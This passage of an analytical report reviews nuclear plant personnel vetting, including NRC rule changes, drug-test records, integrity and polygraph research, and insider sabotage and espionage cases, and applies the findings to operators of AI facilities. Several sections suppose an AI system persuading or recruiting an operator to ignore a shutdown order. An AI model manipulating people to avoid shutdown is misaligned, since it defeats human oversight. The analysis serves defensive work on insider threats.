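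Plants would stop sending the NRC annual reports on fatigue. They could also apply alternative work-hour limits for up to 60 days when a storm, an epidemic or a similar event forces staff to stay on site. The NRC allowed such arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example at the Quad Cities plant in April 2020.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. That is about $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of it going to the industry. These totals include changes to guard forces, physical barriers and spent fuel storage, so they don't isolate the savings from vetting staff less.

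#### Criticism and current status

The UCS opposes the package. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, said the clear objective was "simply to save reactor owners money". He objected that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who might arrive late and lack the training to stop a terrorist attack. He also warned that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. But he welcomed tighter protection for certain fuels that terrorists might want for a weapon.

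Lyman's statement concerns outside attackers and does not discuss the vetting changes, but the two are connected because an insider whom colleagues miss will do less harm if guards, barriers and alarms remain strong. The Oak Ridge researchers described behavioral observation as one layer of defense, and the proposal would allow plants to weaken several layers at once.

NRC staff explained the proposal at a virtual public meeting in mid-July, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). If the commission adopts the rule on its proposed schedule, the changes will take effect 30 days after it publishes the final version, and plants will have 180 days from publication to comply.

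Some of the NRC's proposed relaxations rely on the record of existing plants, which have reported on their fitness-for-duty programs for about 35 years. The commission asked the public whether the relaxations should also apply to new reactors, which have no such record. AI facilities would have no record either, so they couldn't justify lighter vetting by pointing to decades of good results elsewhere.

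### Matching vetting to possible harm

The most far-reaching vetting change would apply to plants where staff could do little damage. A plant would first look for achievable target sets, which are those that the attackers it plans for could defeat, causing radiation doses above set limits that nobody could prevent in time. If it found none, it would then determine why.

Some plants would rely on an operator, a guard or an alarm to stop an attack. The NRC calls these active measures. Such plants would have to keep their full vetting programs, because a corrupt operator could fail to act. Only plants where the reactor's design alone would keep the release within the limits would be exempt from psychological assessment and full observation training. Instead of the training course, they could give staff brief guidance on reporting odd behavior, similar to the government's "If you see something,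 say something" campaign.

Plants that use the waiver would still have to vet people. Under the lighter program in the eCFR, a plant must investigate a person's background and get their signed consent before each reinvestigation. The NRC expects the proposed alternatives to be usable mainly by newer designs, which have built-in security features, so the waiver would probably change little at today's large plants.

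A separate NRC proposal for microreactors, published in May 2026, follows similar reasoning. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the owner of such a reactor could design its own fitness-for-duty program by showing either that the radiation dose after an accident would stay within 1 rem without any action by an operator, or that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above that level. Owners who can't show either could choose another new program that allows supervisors to observe staff by live video and audio.

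The principle is older than these proposals. A rule from the 1980s, available at FindLaw, required sites with special nuclear material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, to identify every job that would let a person steal it or commit dangerous sabotage. Sites had to consider what the person could do alone, with help from someone who lacked the same clearance, or by directing or coercing others. A manager who never touches the material could therefore need the strictest vetting. Similarly, the fatigue rule is more lenient with engineers because other people check their work before it can cause harm.

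The principle would put an AI facility operator under the full program. If a law relies on a person to cut the power, that person's action is an active measure in the NRC's sense, and a bribed or persuaded operator could defeat it by doing nothing. To justify lighter vetting, a company would have to show that the system could not cause serious harm even if the operator failed to act, not just that the operator is there to keep it safe. If the company could show that, the law would hardly need the operator. Other staff, such as a technician who can only replace a failed fan while a colleague watches, could reasonably face fewer checks.

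The approach depends on a sound estimate of the possible harm. Nuclear engineers can calculate a radiation dose and compare it with a limit, but Lyman and the NRC still disagree about how large a release security forces should have to prevent. AI facilities have no obvious equivalent measure of harm. A regulator would have to use much rougher estimates to decide which jobs are critical, and a mistake could leave the employee most useful to bribe in the group with the fewest checks.

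## What test records and screening studies show

Drug and alcohol testing has a fuller public record than most parts of nuclear vetting. Plants report their results to the NRC each year, and these reports show roughly how often people test positive and which groups they belong to. The evidence on psychological tests, credit checks and lie detectors comes mostly from other workplaces, where researchers compared people's scores with how they behaved.

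### The drug and alcohol results

According to draft figures in the NRC's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021), 69 facilities tested 124,398 people in 2020, and 1,045 of them, or 0.84 percent, had a positive result. The NRC counts a person as positive for failing a drug or alcohol test, tampering with a specimen or refusing the test. The NRC's *Performance Reports* page lists annual summaries up to 2015, and later totals come from slides that NRC staff presented to a federal advisory board on drug testing.

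About two-thirds of these people, roughly 700, failed before they received access. Another 23 percent, roughly 240 people who already had badges, failed random tests. The remaining 100 or so failed other tests, such as those that follow an accident or a colleague's report.

Contractors fail much more often than the plants' own employees. The table below combines the 2021 slides with earlier NRC slides (2018, 2019).

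| Positive rate | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, all tests | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.28% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Contractors, all tests | 1.00% | 1.04% | 1.06% | 1.10% | 1.09% |
| Employees, random tests | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Contractors, random tests | 0.80% | 0.89% | 0.68% | 0.86% | 0.92% |

In its 2026 proposal, the NRC says contractors test positive at two to three times the rate of employees. The gap in these five years was wider, at 3.4 to 4.5 times for all tests and four to six times for random tests. The NRC's figure covers the whole 35-year record, so the gap may have been narrower in earlier decades. Random tests give the fairer comparison because contractors who move between plants probably take more pre-access tests, which people fail more often.

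Employees and contractors also fail tests for different reasons. In 2020, alcohol was the most common finding among employees, at 38 percent, followed by marijuana at 35 percent. Among contractors, marijuana accounted for 44 percent. Refusals accounted for 23 percent among contractors, compared with 6 percent among employees.

The 2021 slides give a separate rate only for random tests, but older NRC figures cover each type. These are the results for 1997:

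| Type of test | Tests | Positive results | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-access | 84,320 | 1,096 | 1.30% |
| Random | 60,829 | 172 | 0.28% |
| For cause | 722 | 149 | 20.64% |
| Follow-up | 3,296 | 31 | 0.94% |

Plants found about one violation in every 350 random tests, compared with about one in every five for-cause tests. This is some evidence that supervisors and co-workers can recognize a colleague who has been drinking or using drugs. But nearly four in five for-cause tests were negative, so reasonable suspicions were usually wrong, or at least impossible to confirm. Suspicions about bribery would presumably be wrong at least as often, and no laboratory test could settle them.

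The nuclear workforce tests positive less often than American workers in general. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that promotes workplace safety, cites a positive rate of 4.4 percent for drug tests in the US workforce in 2024, about five times the nuclear rate for 2020. The two figures come from different years and may cover different drugs, and the nuclear rate also counts alcohol. The difference is large enough that it is probably real, but it could be because testing changes people's habits or because drug users apply for other jobs.

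### Attempts to cheat

According to the NRC's proposal, about 25 to 30 percent of the drug testing violations that plants identify each year are attempts to cheat. The share was higher from 2017 to 2020, at 31 to 35 percent, and fell to just under 30 percent in 2021 and 2022, according to the NRC's *Program Updates* (2023). Draft figures for 2022 show that plants caught 264 attempts. Contractors made 94 percent of them, and employees across the industry made about 17. Three-quarters of sites reported at least one attempt.

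Most attempts to cheat happen at the pre-access test. In 2020, more than 200 of the roughly 700 people who failed at that stage failed for trying to cheat.

An attempt to cheat is the closest the test record comes to direct evidence of untrustworthiness, because the person planned to deceive others to get or keep access. But most of these people were presumably hiding drug use, not planning to sabotage the reactor. The count leaves out everyone who cheated successfully, so the true rate of drug use must be somewhat higher than the official one.

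The NRC wants to make cheating harder by letting plants test saliva in every situation where they now test urine. A collector can watch a person give a saliva sample without invading their privacy. Now, plants may use saliva only when they already have reason to watch the donor closely.

Laboratories also make mistakes, so plants check them by sending in disguised samples with known contents. In 2022 one laboratory missed an opioid in such a sample because a data entry operator had typed the wrong testing code. The NRC says these samples reveal unsatisfactory work every year, and that one laboratory's error can affect many plants because the industry uses only a few laboratories.

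The proposal would nonetheless reduce these checks. Plants now send a new laboratory at least 30 disguised samples in the first 90 days, but that minimum would fall to the usual 10 per quarter. Plants would also stop their annual audits of the laboratories, which the NRC considers redundant because government inspectors visit every certified laboratory twice a year.

### The proposed cut in random testing

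Under current rules, a plant must carry out random tests each year equal in number to at least 50 percent of the people in its testing pool. The NRC proposes to lower this to 25 percent for most of the licensee's employees. Licensed reactor operators, security personnel, the staff who run the fitness-for-duty program, and supervisors who direct safety or security work would stay at 50 percent. Contractors and vendors would also stay at 50 percent, according to Pillsbury's summary of the proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's rulemakings, lists January 12, 2027, as the target date for the final rule.

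At a 50 percent annual testing rate, fewer than half the staff take a test in a given year, because some people are drawn more than once. Suppose a plant with 1,000 employees draws ten names a week for 50 weeks, each time from the full list. An employee has a 99 percent chance of not being drawn in any one week. The chance of not being drawn all year is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. If the plant draws only five names a week, the weekly chance rises to 99.5 percent and the yearly chance to about 78 percent.

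| Period | Chance of no test at 50 percent a year | Chance of no test at 25 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 78% |
| 2 years | 37% | 61% |
| 3 years | 22% | 47% |
| 5 years | 8% | 29% |

At the lower rate, more than a quarter of employees could go five years without a random test. A heavy user who would fail on any day would still have a 78 percent chance of getting through a year without being caught. Someone who uses drugs only on occasional weekends would have an even better chance, since the test would have to fall within the few days when traces remain.

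The NRC's main justification is that employees rarely fail tests. At the 2020 rate of 0.23 percent, random testing of a workforce of 10,000 would produce 11 or 12 positives a year under the current rule and about six under the new one. Plants would run 2,500 fewer tests and miss roughly six people. That seems reasonable if those six could do little harm. The people with the most direct control over the reactor would still face the higher testing rate.

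However, the proposal divides workers in a slightly odd way. A supervisor who directs maintenance on a backup pump would stay at 50 percent, as would a contractor who repairs the pump, but an employee who does the same repair could drop to 25 percent. The NRC's figures support treating contractors and employees differently, but they measure how often people fail tests, not how much damage each person could do.

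The NRC also can't be sure that employees will keep failing drug tests as rarely as they do now, because the current record comes from testing at the higher rate. If some employees avoid drugs because they expect a test, halving the number of tests might weaken the deterrent, and plants would have fewer tests to detect any increase in drug use.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody knows how many people the testing programs have deterred. A low positive rate could mean that tests discourage drug use, that drug users stay away from the industry, or that they have learned to avoid detection. Separating these explanations would require a similar group of nuclear workers who faced no tests, which the regulations don't allow.

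The test records also contain nothing about bribery, coercion or ideology. The eCFR's *Fitness-for-duty program performance data* requires plants to report the random testing rate, the drugs they test for, and the test results for employees and contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these annual reports to look for trends and problems in the testing programs.

An AI company that adopted the same tests could therefore learn how many of its staff use drugs, but not how many someone could recruit. To judge tools meant to directly identify untrustworthy people, it would need research from outside the nuclear industry.

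### Psychological inventories

Researchers usually judge a screening test by how well people's scores match their later behavior. They express the match as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Sabotage and espionage are too rare to study this way, so researchers usually look at theft, absence or trouble with a supervisor instead.

The best-known inventory is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements that clinicians developed to identify mental disorders. Police departments often use it to screen recruits. Police officers are a useful comparison because they hold a position of trust and some take bribes.

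In *Identifying MMPI-2 Predictors of Police Officer Integrity and Misconduct* (2007), Martin Sellbom, Gary Fischler and Yossef Ben-Porath studied 291 male officers and found that some MMPI-2 scales, including those for cynicism and antisocial behavior, helped predict which officers would get into trouble. But the relationships were modest, and many officers with worrying scores caused no problems. The departments had already rejected some applicants through psychological screening, so the study may understate how useful the MMPI-2 is for hiring.

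*Police Integrity*, a 1997 study by Jennifer Boes, Callie Chandler and Howard Timm for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, looked at corruption more directly. It compared 439 officers whom departments had disciplined for violating the public's trust with 439 who had clean records. Personality scores from before hiring differed somewhat between the groups, but other misconduct on the job predicted corruption better than any of the tests did, which supports monitoring people after they start work.

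The sample in that study was chosen so that half the officers were corrupt. The proportion would be far smaller in a real police force or power station, so even if a score separated the two groups fairly well, most of the people it flagged could still be honest.

Neither study examined whether an inventory can identify someone whom a skilled outsider could persuade. The MMPI may be good at finding applicants whose symptoms would make them unsafe at a control panel, which is closer to its purpose under the nuclear rule.

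### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict dishonesty at work. Some include direct questions about theft, such as whether the applicant has ever taken goods from an employer. Others measure traits such as dependability and respect for rules. The nuclear access rule doesn't require integrity tests.

Defenders of integrity tests often cite Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt's *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), which combined 665 results covering more than 576,000 data points. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, and found that the tests predicted disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone. The second finding matters at an AI facility, where the worry is a single betrayal by someone who may otherwise be a model employee.

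Much of the early research on integrity tests came from companies that sell them. Chad Van Iddekinge and three colleagues were more selective in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), which covered 104 studies that met professional standards. They estimated that test scores had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with harmful behavior at work. The correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

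The correlation between test scores and harmful behavior was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. People who admit to theft on a test may also be more willing to admit to it in a survey, which would make the test look more accurate than it is. Using employers' records would make it look less accurate, because they omit any misconduct the employer never discovered.

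A correlation of 0.15 gives a reviewing official little reason to trust or distrust a particular person. In a workforce where half the people have a disciplinary record, about 57 percent of the worse-scoring half would have one, compared with about 43 percent of the better-scoring half. A test with that correlation could still save a large retailer money over thousands of hires.

In a 2012 reply, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt argued that the newer analysis had left out too many relevant studies and had not adequately corrected for flaws in the data. The dispute concerns ordinary misconduct, and neither side tested whether integrity scores predict who will sell access to a facility.

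### Credit history

In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (2012), Jeremy Bernerth and three colleagues tested whether credit scores predict conduct at work. They obtained employees' actual credit scores and asked supervisors to rate the employees' work. Employees with better scores tended to be more conscientious and perform better, but the scores did not predict theft, rule-breaking or similar misconduct.

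In the same year, Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer published a study of fewer than 200 people who had worked for a financial services company. The workers' credit histories did not predict their performance ratings or whether the company dismissed them.

Both studies were small, and neither involved an outsider offering money. A person who would never steal from a cash register might still accept $50,000 from a stranger to save the family home, so the studies don't rule out a link between debt and bribery. They do undermine the idea that a poor credit report reveals a dishonest character. It makes more sense to treat serious debt as a source of pressure, which an employer could relieve with a loan or financial counseling.

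They also lend some support to the NRC's proposal to stop repeating credit checks, at least as far as ordinary misconduct is concerned.

### The polygraph

People who want stricter vetting for AI staff often suggest the polygraph, which is not part of the nuclear plant rules. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The examiner has to infer lies from signs of arousal, which may also come from fear or embarrassment. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers in the United States from screening their staff this way, but it exempts government agencies and certain security contractors.

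The most thorough assessment is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unconnected to the nuclear regulator with the same initials. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, requested it. The council's committee found 57 studies good enough to use.

The committee measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. This index runs from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1, which is perfect. The median was 0.86 in laboratory experiments, where volunteers typically committed a mock crime, and 0.89 in seven datasets from real investigations. The figure from real investigations may overstate the test's accuracy, because researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and examiners tend to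 press for a confession when someone fails.

Nearly all of this polygraph research concerned specific incidents, such as a particular theft, where the examiner can ask about a known event. Screening requires vaguer questions, such as whether the person has ever given secrets to a foreign government, and even honest people may hesitate over what counts. The committee expected the polygraph to be less accurate for screening, but had very little direct evidence. It also warned that people with training and a strong motive might learn to beat the test.

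### The base-rate problem

The committee's main objection is that even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly innocent people when the base rate, the share of dangerous people in the workforce, is very low.

To illustrate this, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. That accuracy was generous, since it exceeded the median in both kinds of study and screening is harder. An examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must be to count as a failure. If the examiner sets that threshold to catch 80 percent of the spies, the test will also fail about 16 percent of the other employees.

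Eight of the ten spies would fail, and so would 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees. Of the 1,606 people who failed, about one in 200 would be a spy. The other two spies would pass, along with 8,392 innocent employees.

The examiner could instead demand much stronger signs of deception before failing someone. Only 39 innocent people would then fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass and keep their jobs. Even among those who failed, only about one in 20 would be a spy.

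A large AI facility might have a workforce of 500. Suppose that one of them has agreed to ignore a shutdown order, and that the company uses the same test:

| Result | 10,000 employees, 10 spies | 500 staff, 1 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **Examiner fails people on weaker signs** | | |
| Guilty people who fail | 8 | 80% chance that the person fails |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | About 80 |
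| **Examiner fails people only on strong signs** | | |
| Guilty people who fail | 2 | 20% chance that the person fails |
| Innocent people who fail | 39 | About 2 |

On the more sensitive setting, the company would have to investigate about 80 innocent people, and the compromised operator would still have a one in five chance of passing. On the stricter setting, it would usually accuse two innocent people and clear the compromised operator.

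The company also wouldn't know that it had a traitor. If all 500 people were honest, about 80 would still fail on the sensitive setting, so the company would learn almost nothing from the number of failures.

If the company retested everyone who failed, and the errors in the two tests were unrelated, the number of innocent people under suspicion would fall from 80 to about 13. But the chance of catching the compromised operator would also fall, from 80 percent to 64 percent. More than 13 innocent people would probably remain under suspicion, because an anxious person who fails once is likely to be anxious the next time.

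Drug testing largely avoids this problem even though few nuclear employees use drugs. A laboratory and a physician check each positive result, so false accusations should be rare. In the 500-person example, a test that catches 80 percent of the guilty would have to fail fewer than one innocent person in 600 for a person who failed to be more likely guilty than innocent. No polygraph, personality inventory or integrity test comes close to that accuracy, and software that flags suspicious staff would have to meet the same standard.

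### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of screening reply that security officers use the test as one of several sources of information, while the calculation treats it as a final verdict. A failed polygraph might lead to an interview or a review of bank records, and nobody has to lose a job over the result alone. If sabotage of a facility could do enormous harm, investigating 80 innocent people might be justified.

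That argument is strongest when the next step can settle the matter. Investigators might resolve a suspicion of bribery by finding an unexplained payment. They would have much more trouble clearing someone suspected of sympathizing with an AI system. To be safe, the company might then exclude about 80 honest people, nearly a sixth of its workforce of 500.

Defenders also argue that the polygraph deters people. A would-be spy may not apply for a job that requires a polygraph, and an employee may turn down a bribe for fear of the next test. Some people also confess during the examination. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value of this kind, partly because experiments have shown that people admit more when they believe a machine can tell if they are lying. However, its committee pointed out that this value depends on people's belief in the test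 and would shrink if they learned how often it fails.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for security screening of federal employees. It also worried that officials would relax other precautions around people who had passed. The Department of Energy at first proposed to keep its screening program largely unchanged, but narrowed it in 2006.

Polygraphs would also deter some recruits more than others. A technician considering a bribe might well think about the next test. An operator whose child has been threatened may fear the person who made the threat more than the polygraph. One who believes that keeping the system running is right may feel they have nothing to hide.

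Similar limits apply to screening in layers. If three separate checks each caught 40 percent of dangerous people, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 78 percent. But if each check also wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent staff, about 14 percent of them would be flagged at least once, or roughly 71 people in a workforce of 500.

The failures are also likely to be related. A credit report, a drug test and a personality inventory all look for signs of an existing problem, so an operator who has none would probably pass all three, even in the week after an outsider had talked them into leaving the power on.

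## Cases of insiders who had passed vetting

Some people pass every check and do harm anyway. Their cases show in detail how vetting fails, but not how often, because its successes usually leave no record. When a plant turns away an applicant who would later have taken a bribe, nobody learns that the rejection prevented it. Insiders who haven't been caught are also missing from the record.

The nuclear cases are few, and several are older than today's rules. An NRC study counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at American reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) by nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford.

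### Sabotage at two American plants

In May 1979, inspectors at the Surry power station in Virginia found that someone had poured a corrosive chemical onto 62 of the 64 fuel assemblies waiting to go into a reactor. The fuel was in a locked building with an alarm. The company gave access cards only to people who had passed a background screening, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). A company vice-president said at the time that the fuel had suffered little damage, if any, according to NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*.

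Six weeks later, after an FBI investigation, two employees surrendered. They said they had wanted to draw attention to poor security and safety at the plant. The judge dropped the charges of conspiracy and breaking and entering, along with a lesser charge of damage, because the company had authorized both men to enter vital areas alone. The jury convicted them of intentionally damaging an electricity facility and set the minimum sentence of two years in prison, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). A law against sabotage at AI facilities would likewise fail to cover authorized operators if it relied on trespass.

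Neither notice mentions any warning from colleagues. The NRC imposed no new requirements on other plants and simply advised them to take extra care.

The second case was at San Onofre in California, where an internal investigation in 2012 found "evidence of potential tampering" with a backup diesel generator. The company reported the finding to the NRC. The reactors were shut down at the time, but the generator would have failed if the plant had lost outside power. Bunn and Sagan call the case apparent insider sabotage. That August the company had announced plans to cut 730 jobs, which would have given many people a grievance, but no public evidence connects the cuts to the generator.

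### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley's case matters because he held unescorted access to nuclear plants for years and nobody reported what he was saying at work. He is not known to have damaged a plant.

Mobley was a general laborer at six American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He spent 76 weeks at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey and two to four weeks at each of the others, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). His position required the full set of checks for unescorted access. He had no access to computer systems or protected security information and, according to Bunn and Sagan, could not enter vital areas.

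In March 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested Mobley as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. He was accused of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital, and a court in Sanaa sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2015. Reuters reported that he was convicted of killing an intelligence officer and that he and his family denied any ties to militants. Firstpost's *Yemen court sentences US national to 10 years in prison* (2015) quoted a judicial source who said the court had also convicted him of links to al-Qaeda.

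After the arrest, the nuclear industry looked into his time at the plants. Investigators learned that he had called non-Muslims infidels and told co-workers that they were brothers in the union, "but if a Holy War comes, look out". Someone had also seen a picture of a mushroom cloud on a website open on his own computer. One employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of all this, but it came out only during the investigation.

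The training may partly explain why coworkers stayed silent. Inspectors who reviewed these programs told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they were essentially meant to help staff recognize colleagues who abuse drugs or alcohol. The course covered signs such as shaky hands, tired eyes and outbursts of temper. A worker trained to look for these signs could hear a remark about holy war and take it for a bad joke.

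The auditors also found a weakness in the checks before access. Many former employers would confirm only the dates of a job because they feared a lawsuit, and a plant could then accept a pay stub instead. However, the NRC's managers said there was no evidence that Mobley had been radicalized before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If they were right, even frank answers from his earlier employers might not have helped.

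The auditors recommended that the NRC get direct access to the industry's shared database of people with badges, so that its inspectors would no longer have to ask the plants for the records. The government redacted the recommendation on observation training before releasing the audit. According to Security Magazine, the NRC said it would improve its procedures.

### Koeberg and Doel

The most dramatic known attack by a nuclear insider took place in South Africa in 1982. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African fencing champion, set off explosives at the Koeberg plant before it began operating. One charge was directly on top of a reactor's steel pressure vessel. He was working with the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. Bunn and Sagan believe that he, like the San Onofre saboteur, meant to send a message rather than spread radioactivity.

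Wilkinson had worked at Koeberg before. He took plans of the plant to the ANC, which asked him to go back and carry out the attack himself, and he got another job there. Unlike an honest employee who changes after joining, he already intended to attack when the plant rehired him. His case is a reason for caution about the American rules that let returning workers skip some of the checks, since their intentions may have changed while they were away.

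In August 2014 someone deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the main turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor shut down safely but stayed out of service until December. The repair alone cost €30 million, according to AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the total cost at almost €140 million, including the shutdown.

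The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reported that investigators believed the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They never identified the person. There were too many possible suspects because the relevant places had no cameras and the plant had not properly matched each person's badge to their work areas. Prosecutors considered terrorism, but nobody claimed responsibility, and the saboteur may instead have been an employee with a grudge.

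Earlier warnings had concerned equipment rather than a person. Investigators found evidence that someone had filled locks with glue and shut down pumps. A Belgian energy expert quoted by BRF said there were two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before the turbine was damaged.

Afterwards the plant stopped letting people enter certain sensitive areas alone. *Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel, lists many more cameras, extra locks, stricter access controls and further security training. The Belgian regulator also imposed tighter measures on the country's other nuclear plants, according to *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* in The Brussels Times. Most of these changes limit what a person can do unobserved, and they would help even if vetting never improved.

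### Three other Belgian cases

From 2009 to 2012, Ilyass Boughalab inspected welds for a contractor at the Doel nuclear plant, where he had access to the most secure areas. He left for Syria in November 2012, joined a jihadist group and died there. The Brussels Times reported that his employer had been very pleased with his work. His family said he was radicalized after he received his security clearances, according to the Indian news outlet NDTV. Nobody has shown that he harmed the plant, and he had been gone for almost two years when someone sabotaged the turbine. In 2013, after he had left, Belgium passed a law to strengthen its clearance procedures (Center for Public Integrity, 2016).

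According to Worldcrunch, a nuclear engineer at Doel was in line for a senior management job until he admitted holding radical Islamist views and the company dismissed him. The authorities later confirmed that his brother-in-law was a jihadist fighting in Syria. This is one of the few public cases in which an employer acted before any harm occurred. But the engineer confirmed the suspicion himself, which a recruited insider would be unlikely to do.

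The third case concerned coercion. In late 2015 the Belgian police discovered that people linked to that year's Paris attacks had been secretly filming a senior employee of the nuclear research center at Mol. According to Informed Comment (2016), a blog on Middle Eastern affairs, reports suggested that the group might have planned to blackmail or recruit him to get into the site or obtain radioactive material. He had apparently done nothing wrong, so no check on his character would have revealed the danger, which the police found by investigating the people watching him.

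### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan studied failures at intelligence agencies, banks, military bases and other guarded organizations as well as nuclear sites. They drew ten lessons for managers:

1. Serious insiders can turn up in any organization, even one that regards its staff as an elite. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards murdered her.
2. Background checks do not solve the problem.
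3. People can miss or ignore even obvious warning signs.
4. Insiders sometimes conspire. In one database of crimes at guarded sites, about 10 percent involved more than one insider.
5. No single protective measure is enough. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal that they tried.
6. Workplace culture and grievances matter. In a study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad experience such as a dismissal or demotion.
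7. Insiders learn how the security works and plan around it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's records for his own name to see if he was under suspicion.
8. Staff don't always follow the rules. At a US nuclear weapons site, managers told guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target.
9. People who don't intend serious harm can still cause it, through poor judgment or for what they think is a good cause.
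10. Prevention can fail, so a site must also prepare to limit the damage.

The ninth lesson is the closest to the problem of an AI persuading an operator. Bunn and Sagan's leading example is Bruce Ivins, an American army scientist who probably mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Investigators believe he mainly wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. The Surry employees also said they were trying to make their plant safer.

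#### Do background checks solve the problem?

Bunn and Sagan give two reasons why vetting may not be enough. Checks often miss signs of trouble, and a trustworthy person may change later or act under duress. The second reason has good support. If his family is right, Boughalab had nothing to hide when he got his clearances. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years.

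Coercion is the clearest example. In 2004 robbers took the families of two managers of the Northern Bank in Belfast hostage and made the managers help them steal £26 million. The robbers needed both managers because the vault opened only if two worked together. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no background check or monitoring system can stop people from acting to protect their families.

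One case is enough to prove that a check is not sufficient by itself. The cases are weaker evidence that checks often miss detectable signs, because a list of people who passed vetting and then did harm will always make vetting look bad, just as a list of plane crashes would make flying look deadly. The cases also don't show that checks are useless, and the Koeberg case suggests that some attackers already intend harm when they apply.

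#### Do warning signs go unreported?

Mobley's case fits this lesson closely, as does the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, where Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people. For years Hasan had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and superiors, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of paperwork, the army was short of officers with his psychiatric training, and some officers were afraid of appearing to discriminate against a Muslim. He was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to his next commanders by saying nothing.

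These reasons would apply at an AI facility. Skilled staff are hard to replace, and a manager who reports a good engineer for odd opinions risks losing the engineer and being wrong. Contractors who move from site to site can take their problems with them, as Hasan did when he moved to Fort Hood. But the colleague who knew about Mobley's remarks had known him for years, so familiarity doesn't guarantee a report and may even make one less likely.

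In the study of computer sabotage, 97 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker before they attacked. But the researchers looked back at known saboteurs, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless people also worry their colleagues. If one in ten do, a company with 500 staff would have about 50 harmless people to look into.

Some cases do not support the lesson. Boughalab's employer was pleased with him until the day he left. Ana Montes, a Cuban agent who worked as an analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, is a different kind of exception because a colleague did report her. A security officer interviewed her in 1996 but found no reason to investigate further, and she kept her job until her arrest in 2001.

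### When American spies turned, and why

Espionage offers more cases. Most spies steal secrets rather than sabotage equipment, but many of them passed stricter vetting than nuclear workers do, and foreign governments have tried to recruit them using methods an AI system might also use.

The Defense Department set up a research center on personnel security in 1986 because of John Walker's spy ring. According to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), Walker betrayed the navy's trust for 20 years. He was in debt when he first offered navy codes to the Soviet Union. His wife knew about his spying for most of those 20 years, and her call to the FBI after their divorce led to his arrest. The nuclear rules exclude close relatives as references, so investigators vetting plant staff would have no duty to question a spouse.

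*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), an earlier study by the center, used files on 173 people, based largely on open sources. Of those who began spying after 1990, 37 percent had no security clearance that gave them access to classified information, so about 63 percent did. We can't tell from this figure exactly how many were honest when they were cleared. Montes, for example, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined her agency. But Martin and Mercer's finding that deliberate infiltration is less common suggests that most of the cleared spies changed after they were cleared.

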